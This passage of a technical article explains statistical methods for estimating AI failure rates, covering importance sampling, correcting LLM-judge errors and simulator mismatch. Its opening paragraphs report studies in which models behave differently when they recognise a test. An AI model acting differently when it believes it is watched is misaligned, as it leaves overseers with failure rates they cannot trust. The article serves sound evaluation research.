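The evidence that awareness of being tested changes behaviour is narrower. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* studied one model, Qwen3-32B, on one set of requests. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. The researchers then inserted such statements into reasoning that had not mentioned a test, and 10 of 11 insertions shifted compliance in the expected direction. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers altered the model's activations to suppress mentions of being tested, it sometimes became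 more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to provoke misbehaviour. Awareness of being tested can therefore bias a measured failure rate up or down, depending on the kind of test the model infers.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test prompts as tests and never fails on those, but otherwise behaves as it does in real use. Its failure rate in testing is then a fifth of its rate in real use, so an upper confidence limit of 1.49% after 200 prompts with no failures corresponds to 7.4% in real use. A larger sample would narrow the confidence interval without correcting this underestimate.

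Evaluators can at least compare how often a model mentions being tested in evaluations and in real use. Williams and colleagues found similar rates in their simulated conversations and in real traffic, but much higher rates in traditional tests. The Beam report found ordinary rates on its safety tests, except those with jailbreak prompts. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. If a real user's task would make the model equally suspicious, the test result still applies to that task. Suspicion caused by an artificial environment would disappear in real use.

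### Measuring failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that even a representative test would seldom find one. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 responses, an evaluator would need about 300,000 responses without a failure to bring the upper limit down to the true rate. Importance sampling reduces the number of responses needed by deliberately making failures more common in the test and then correcting the estimate for that change.

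Suppose the original model gives response y with probability p(y). The evaluator samples from an altered model that gives y with probability q(y), and weights each failure by p(y)/q(y). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the total number of sampled responses. This estimate is right on average because q(y) × p(y)/q(y) = p(y), as long as the altered model can produce every failure the original can.

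Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, explain how an estimate can be right on average and wrong nearly every time. An invented example shows the problem. A model fails once in 100,000 responses, and the failures take two forms:

- Form A has a probability of 2 in a million, which the altered model raises to 10%.
- Form B has a probability of 8 in a million, which the altered model raises only to 10 in a million.

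In 99% of samples of 1,000 responses, form B never appears. The evaluator sees about 100 failures with equal weights and a reassuringly narrow interval, but the estimate is about five times too low. In the other 1%, a single case of form B has a weight of 0.8 and makes the estimate about 80 times too high.

Yang and colleagues reduce this risk by training the altered model to produce failures while staying close to the original. They tested the method on two small models, with events as rare as one in a billion. On the smaller model, for events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of estimates from 128 samples were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate.

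Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, published in October 2026, use the safety training itself to make failures more common. They compare the probabilities that a model assigns to each next token before and after fine-tuning, then reverse the change and exaggerate it:

log p_α = log p_before + α (log p_before − log p_after) − a normalising constant.

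Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. At higher values, the failures that fine-tuning suppressed become common. In one example, 124 of 1,024 responses failed at α = 4.5. The method uses the token probabilities of those failures to estimate how fast the logarithm of the failure rate changes with α, then extends a straight line back to the real models.

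Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate measured by direct sampling. All the estimates came from versions of one model, Qwen3-8B, writing short code in response to fixed prompts. The worst errors were on longer functions, where a failure can take several forms. The table shows four of the 12 results for such functions. Each result is the estimate divided by the measured rate, so 1 means they match.

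| Directly measured rate | Straight-line estimate | Importance sampling, same responses | Share of directly sampled failures whose program also appeared in the altered model's failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in 100,000 | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| 10 in 100,000 | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| 8 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |
| 390 in 100,000 | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |

Importance sampling failed when the altered model didn't produce the same kinds of failure as the original, and one estimate was 77 times too low. The straight line was usually closer in those cases, but it was once off by a factor of eight. It was also off by a factor of five on another function, where importance sampling did well. An evaluator couldn't tell which case applied from the altered responses alone, because calculating the last column requires a direct sample of the rare failures.

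The intervals don't reliably reveal these errors either. Reichherzer and colleagues give a 95% bootstrap interval for each ratio, and only seven of the 12 intervals contain 1 for the straight-line estimates, compared with ten for importance sampling. They point out that the bootstrap can't account for forms of failure that never appeared in the sample. A developer could use these estimates to check whether fine-tuning made a failure less common, but they can't replace a guaranteed upper limit. If 1,024 ordinary responses to one of these prompts contain no failures, that limit is 0.29%.

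## What happens when the judge or the simulator is wrong?

Suppose that 1% of a model's responses are failures, and that the judge catches 90% of the failures but also flags 2% of the safe responses. The judge then flags

0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.88%

of all responses, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. A Clopper–Pearson interval computed from the flags keeps its coverage guarantee, but only for the 2.88%. As the sample grows, the interval narrows around that figure. It contains the true failure rate of 1% in 48% of samples of 200 responses, 15% of samples of 500 and about 1% of samples of 1,000.

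False alarms matter most when failures are rare, because nearly every response is then acceptable and could be wrongly flagged. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a true rate of 0.1%. Even if the judge flags only 0.1% of acceptable items, about half of its flags are wrong. If it also catches 90% of the real violations, the measured rate is about 0.19%, which is 90% too high.

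Missed failures make the measured failure rate too low, which is more dangerous for a safety claim than false alarms making it too high. Suppose a judge never raises a false alarm but catches only half of the failures. If it flags none of 200 responses, the one-sided 95% upper limit is 1.49% for the rate of flags but 2.97% for the rate of failures.

### Correcting for known error rates

Write θ for the true failure rate, π for the share of responses the judge flags, s for its sensitivity (the share of failures it catches) and f for its false-positive rate (the share of safe responses it flags). Flags come from caught failures and false alarms, so

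π = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (π − f)/(s − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, which also miss some cases and flag some healthy people. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

If s and f are known and s is larger than f, the evaluator can put both ends of a Clopper–Pearson interval through the formula and keep the coverage guarantee. Suppose the judge with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false-positive rate flags 8 of 200 responses. The interval for the rate of flags is 1.74% to 7.73%. The corrected estimate of the failure rate is 2.3%, with an interval from 0% to 6.5%. (The formula gives a negative lower limit, which becomes 0.)

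If the same judge flags none of the 200 responses, the corrected interval is empty. With a 2% false-positive rate, the judge should flag about four responses even if none are failures, and the chance that it flags none is at most 1.8%. The evaluator therefore has reason to suspect that the judge's false-positive rate on these prompts is not 2%.

Dividing by s − f, a quantity called Youden's J, also magnifies any error in the other numbers. The effect is small when J is 0.88, but when J is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the flag rate becomes an error of ten points in the failure rate.

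### When the error rates are themselves estimates

Evaluators usually have to estimate s and f from responses that both people and the judge have graded. These rates are nuisance parameters, like the correlation between related prompts, and the interval is too narrow if evaluators treat the estimates as exact.

Suppose people label 500 randomly chosen responses and find 5 failures. The judge flagged all 5 and 9 of the 495 safe responses. It also flagged 288 of 10,000 other responses that nobody labeled. Lee and colleagues' interval for the failure rate combines the uncertainty in the rate of flags with the uncertainty in the judge's two error rates, and adds imaginary results to each count as Agresti and Coull did. In this example, the interval runs from 0% to 2.7%. Uncertainty in the false-positive rate accounts for about 89% of the variance, so more judge verdicts would barely narrow it.

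The 500 human labels alone give a shorter Clopper–Pearson interval, 0.3% to 2.3%. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which their correction is more precise than human labels alone. At a failure rate of 1%, a judge that is equally accurate on failures and safe responses must be slightly more than 99% accurate to meet this condition. The condition is easiest to meet at rates near 50%, but even so, none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, met it.

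The correction is still far better than using raw verdicts. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that recognised 90% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones, with 1,000 test responses and 200 human labels. Intervals from the raw verdicts had almost no coverage for most values of the true accuracy, while the corrected intervals' coverage stayed close to 95%.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a test for certifying that a failure rate is below a limit α. They translate α into a rate of flags, α′ = f + (s − f)α, and certify the model if the observed rate of flags is below

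α′ − 1.645 × √( α′(1 − α′)/n + α²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − α)²f(1 − f)/m₀ ),

where n is the number of judge verdicts, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled failures and safe responses. The last two terms under the square root make the test stricter when there are few human labels.

The test controls the risk of certifying an unsafe model only approximately, because the theorem allows an extra error that disappears only as all three sample sizes grow. The abstract, however, describes the control as holding at any sample size. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation may be poor when failures are rare. In the example with 500 labels, the judge caught all five failures, so the estimated sensitivity s is 100% and the term s(1 − s) is zero. The test then includes no uncertainty about the sensitivity, although five successes out of five are compatible with a true value not much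 above 50%.

Feng and colleagues suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future remedy. An evaluator could compute separate bounds for the judge's flag rate, sensitivity and false-positive rate, allowing each an error rate of one-third of 5%. The worst combination of the three then gives a guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate, which is 5.7% in the example, compared with 2.1% from the 500 human labels alone. When failures are this rare, an evaluator who needs a guarantee would do better to use only the human labels and ignore the judge's 10,000 verdicts.

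People could instead check every response the judge flags, which removes false alarms but not misses. If they also read 500 randomly chosen responses that the judge passed and find no failures, up to 0.6% of the passed responses could still be failures.

### Errors that differ between subgroups

Applying one pair of judge error rates to every subgroup can give the wrong failure rate for each of them, even when the overall rate is right. In the earlier population of 60% direct requests, 30% role-play prompts and 10% prompts in a less common language, suppose the judge flags 2% of safe responses of every kind but catches only 40% of failures in the less common language. An evaluator who pools the human labels finds a sensitivity of 59% and uses it for every subgroup. The results below assume samples so large that sampling error is negligible.

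| Prompt subgroup | True failure rate | Judge's sensitivity | Rate of flags | Corrected with pooled error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 1% | 90% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| Role-play prompts | 3% | 90% | 4.6% | 4.7% |
| Less common language | 25% | 40% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| All prompts | 4% | 59% | 4.3% | 4.0% |

The overall result is exactly right, so checking the total would not reveal the error. But the interval for the less common language narrows around 16.7%, so its coverage of the true 25% falls to zero.

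Judges are likely to be less reliable in some languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), a study of how readily models write misinformation, found that judges agreed with people on more than 85% of responses in most languages, but agreement was notably lower and more variable in Igbo. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry paper on dangerous capabilities, describes a joint government test with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. In that test, the gaps between judge models and human experts were largest in Japanese and Telugu, so the problem isn't confined to languages with few speakers.

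Fu and Liu, in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five judge models on 25 languages. The consistency of the judges' verdicts across languages averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Consistency also varies by topic. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports fairly high agreement between judges on whether a model had refused a request about violence, but weak agreement on cultural sensitivity. Both results measure consistency rather than accuracy, and judges that agree can all be wrong.

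A judge's error rates can also change with the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. The judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. A developer who reuses judge error rates measured on an older model risks the same mistake.

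One remedy is to estimate the judge's error rates separately for each model and subgroup, but each estimate needs its own human labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) corrected a judge's measurements of how often models recommend items that aren't in a catalogue. For films, one of the judge's two error rates was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected measurements were below zero.

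Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate together with the judge's two error rates, which they restrict to a range that is plausible given the human labels. A further version does this separately for groups of responses, such as those on which the judge was more or less confident. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% relative to the best alternative. But the method accepts some bias to reduce variance, so it can improve estimates but doesn't guarantee coverage.

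### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge without estimating its sensitivity or false-positive rate. It takes four steps.

1. The judge grades every response.
2. People grade a random sample of the same responses.
3. On that sample, the evaluator subtracts the judge's failure rate from the human one. The difference estimates the judge's overall bias.
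4. The evaluator adds this difference to the judge's failure rate on the other responses, and computes an interval that allows for sampling error in both parts.

In the example, people labelled 500 responses and found a failure rate of 1.0%. The judge flagged 2.8% of the same responses, which is 1.8 points higher. It flagged 2.88% of the other 10,000, and subtracting 1.8 points gives a corrected estimate of 1.08%.

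A later version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the judge:

estimate = human rate on the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the rest − judge's rate on the sample).

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ chooses the λ that minimises the estimated variance, so in large samples it is never less precise than the human labels alone. In the example, λ is about 0.33. The table compares the methods' 95% intervals when the true rate is 1%.

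| Method | Interval |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts alone, Clopper–Pearson | 2.6% to 3.2% |
| Human labels alone, Clopper–Pearson | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| Human labels alone, Wald | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| Correction with estimated error rates | 0% to 2.7% |
| PPI | 0% to 2.3% |
| PPI++ | 0.3% to 1.7% |

PPI++ gives the shortest interval that contains the true rate, but some of the apparent improvement comes from its normal approximation. PPI and PPI++ should both be compared with the Wald interval, which uses the same approximation. Its upper limit is only slightly higher than that of PPI++.

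The approximation is very poor when the human-labeled sample contains no failures. PPI++ then computes no relationship between the judge's verdicts and the human labels, sets λ to zero and produces an interval of 0% to 0%, as the Wald method does. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which combines machine predictions with an adaptive choice of which items to label, also reports severe undercoverage on a dataset of rare events.

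PPI requires the labelled responses to be representative of the rest, whereas Rogan and Gladen's correction requires only that the judge's error rates be the same in the labelled and unlabelled responses. An evaluator who collects extra failures for people to label can therefore use Rogan and Gladen's formula. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this in simulations where the share of correct answers differed between the labelled sample and the test. The average bias of Rogan and Gladen's correction stayed below 0.7 percentage points. The average bias of the paper's own method, which calibrates the judge's numerical scores, reached 14 percentage points.

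Prediction-powered inference (PPI) needs a random sample of human labels from each subgroup it is applied to. *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers* (2026) applied it separately to nine languages to measure differences between them. With about 6 annotated documents per language, PPI did worse than counting the classifier's labels. With about 22 it did equally well, and with about 58 it was clearly better.

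### Why high agreement is not enough

Arawjo's September 2026 paper contains the most extensive tests of PPI for small evaluations. Arawjo built corrected versions of nine standard significance tests and simulated 2,046 situations for each in which there was no real difference, using judges with many kinds and sizes of bias. The corrected tests produced false positives close to the intended 5% of the time, while tests on the raw judge scores often produced far more.

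These results require that the responses people label be chosen at random. When Arawjo broke this condition, the tests' error control got worse. An evaluator who labels the most interesting responses, or the first 30 in the file, loses the guarantee. The labels used for the correction must also be separate from any used to improve the judge's instructions, or the judge will look more accurate on them than it is elsewhere.

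Arawjo's software does not report corrected statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each condition. These samples are too small for rare failures. If the failure rate is 1%, a sample of 15 contains no failures 86% of the time, and a sample of 30 contains none 74% of the time. Arawjo also warns that PPI treats perfect agreement in a small sample as proof of a perfect judge, and suggests adding two imaginary responses to the labelled sample, one false alarm and one missed failure.

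Researchers often justify using raw judge scores by reporting high agreement with people. Arawjo found that this doesn't prevent false positives. For ratings on a five-point scale, the risk was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90 on common measures, a range that researchers call "almost perfect". For pass/fail data, higher agreement did reduce the risk, but a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 could still come with a false-positive rate of about 37%. (Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters beyond what chance would produce.)

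A small bias in favour of one group hardly affects agreement on individual responses, but a large sample can make it look like a real difference between groups. Arawjo shows this with 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Trained human raters gave the topics similar scores (p = 0.47). The average score from six judge models had a kappa of 0.66 with the human raters on a labelled sample, yet a standard test on the judges' scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019). The judges had rated essays on one topic too high and those on another too low. A test that used 30 human labels per topic to correct the judges' scores found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Over 300 random choices of which essays to label, the corrected test gave a false positive 5.0% of the time.

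Raw percentage agreement is even less informative when failures are rare. The judge at the start of this section agrees with people on 97.9% of responses, but its kappa is only 0.46, and the failure rate measured with it is almost three times the true rate.

A more useful number is ρ², the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With m human labels among N responses, PPI++ is about as precise as

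m / [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)]

human labels alone. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which in the simulations was worth about 50% more labels, and advises against using a judge whose ρ² is below 0.2. The judge in the example has a ρ² of 0.27, so it makes 500 labels worth about 680.

For an evaluation with only 200 prompts, the simplest solution is for people to grade every response. That removes the judge model's errors, although human graders also disagree and make mistakes, and all these corrections assume the human labels are correct. In a larger evaluation, people could grade every response in the smallest subgroups and a random sample of the rest.

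### When the simulator is wrong

A confidence set calibrated on simulations depends on the simulator in the same way that a corrected failure rate depends on the judge's error rates. For an AI evaluation, the simulator has to reproduce at least these features:

- the failure rates that are possible in each subgroup, and each subgroup's share of the prompts;
- the correlation between variants of a template and between repeated responses to a prompt;
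- the judge's error rates, including any differences between subgroups;
- the sampling settings, such as the temperature, the number of tries and the rule for when to stop.

One wrong value in the simulator can make the upper limit fall below the true failure rate much more often than expected. In the earlier design with 20 templates and ten variants of each, a run with no failures gives an upper limit of 2.1% if the simulator assumes a correlation of 0.1. Suppose the correlation is actually 0.5 and the true failure rate is 2.2%. A run with no failures, which puts the limit below the true rate, then occurs 27% of the time instead of the roughly 4% expected under the simulator's assumption.

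The regression check of coverage can't detect this error if it uses the same simulator. Both the cutoffs and the test data then come from a simulation with a correlation of 0.1, so the check finds the right coverage for data with that correlation. More runs would only measure that coverage more precisely.

An evaluator can use real data to detect some faults in the simulator. If all eight failures in an evaluation came from one template, the evaluator could see that a simulator with a correlation of 0.1 almost never produces that pattern. But a run with no failures gives no information about the correlation.

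Carzon and colleagues show how far coverage can fall when a method's training data don't match the data it is applied to. They trained a generative model on a biased selection of stars to estimate stars' properties from their light. For large regions of possible values, the resulting credible sets had almost no chance of containing the true value. After recalibration, coverage was close to the intended 90% everywhere. The low coverage came from the choice of training stars, not from a wrong simulator.

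Evaluators can check parts of a simulator against real data. Human labels on real responses show the judge's errors, and repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary. But these data can't test the coverage of the final interval, because that would require knowing the model's true failure rate.

### Language models as users and prompt writers

Some evaluators use a language model to play the user or write the test prompts, so they can produce thousands of cases. The resulting interval is for the failure rate on prompts that this model writes. If 50 of 10,000 such prompts cause a failure, the Clopper–Pearson interval is 0.4% to 0.7%, assuming the prompts are independent. The failure rate on prompts from real people could be far outside that interval.

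PPI doesn't always help, because, as Arawjo explains, the correction gains precision only if the model's output varies with the human result from case to case. A judge can meet this condition when it grades a particular essay, since a person can grade the same essay. But if a simulated user is given only the name of the product it is testing, its prediction is the same for every participant who tried that product, and the corrected result is no more precise than the human data alone. Basing each simulated user on a real person's profile or record might help, but Arawjo says this would need separate validation.

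An evaluator could apply the same idea to prompts by having a language model rewrite real requests, then testing both versions of a random sample of them. The difference in failure rates would estimate the bias from rewriting. If failures on the originals were unrelated to failures on the rewrites, PPI++ would set λ close to zero, and even 10,000 additional rewrites would add almost nothing to the evidence from the real requests.
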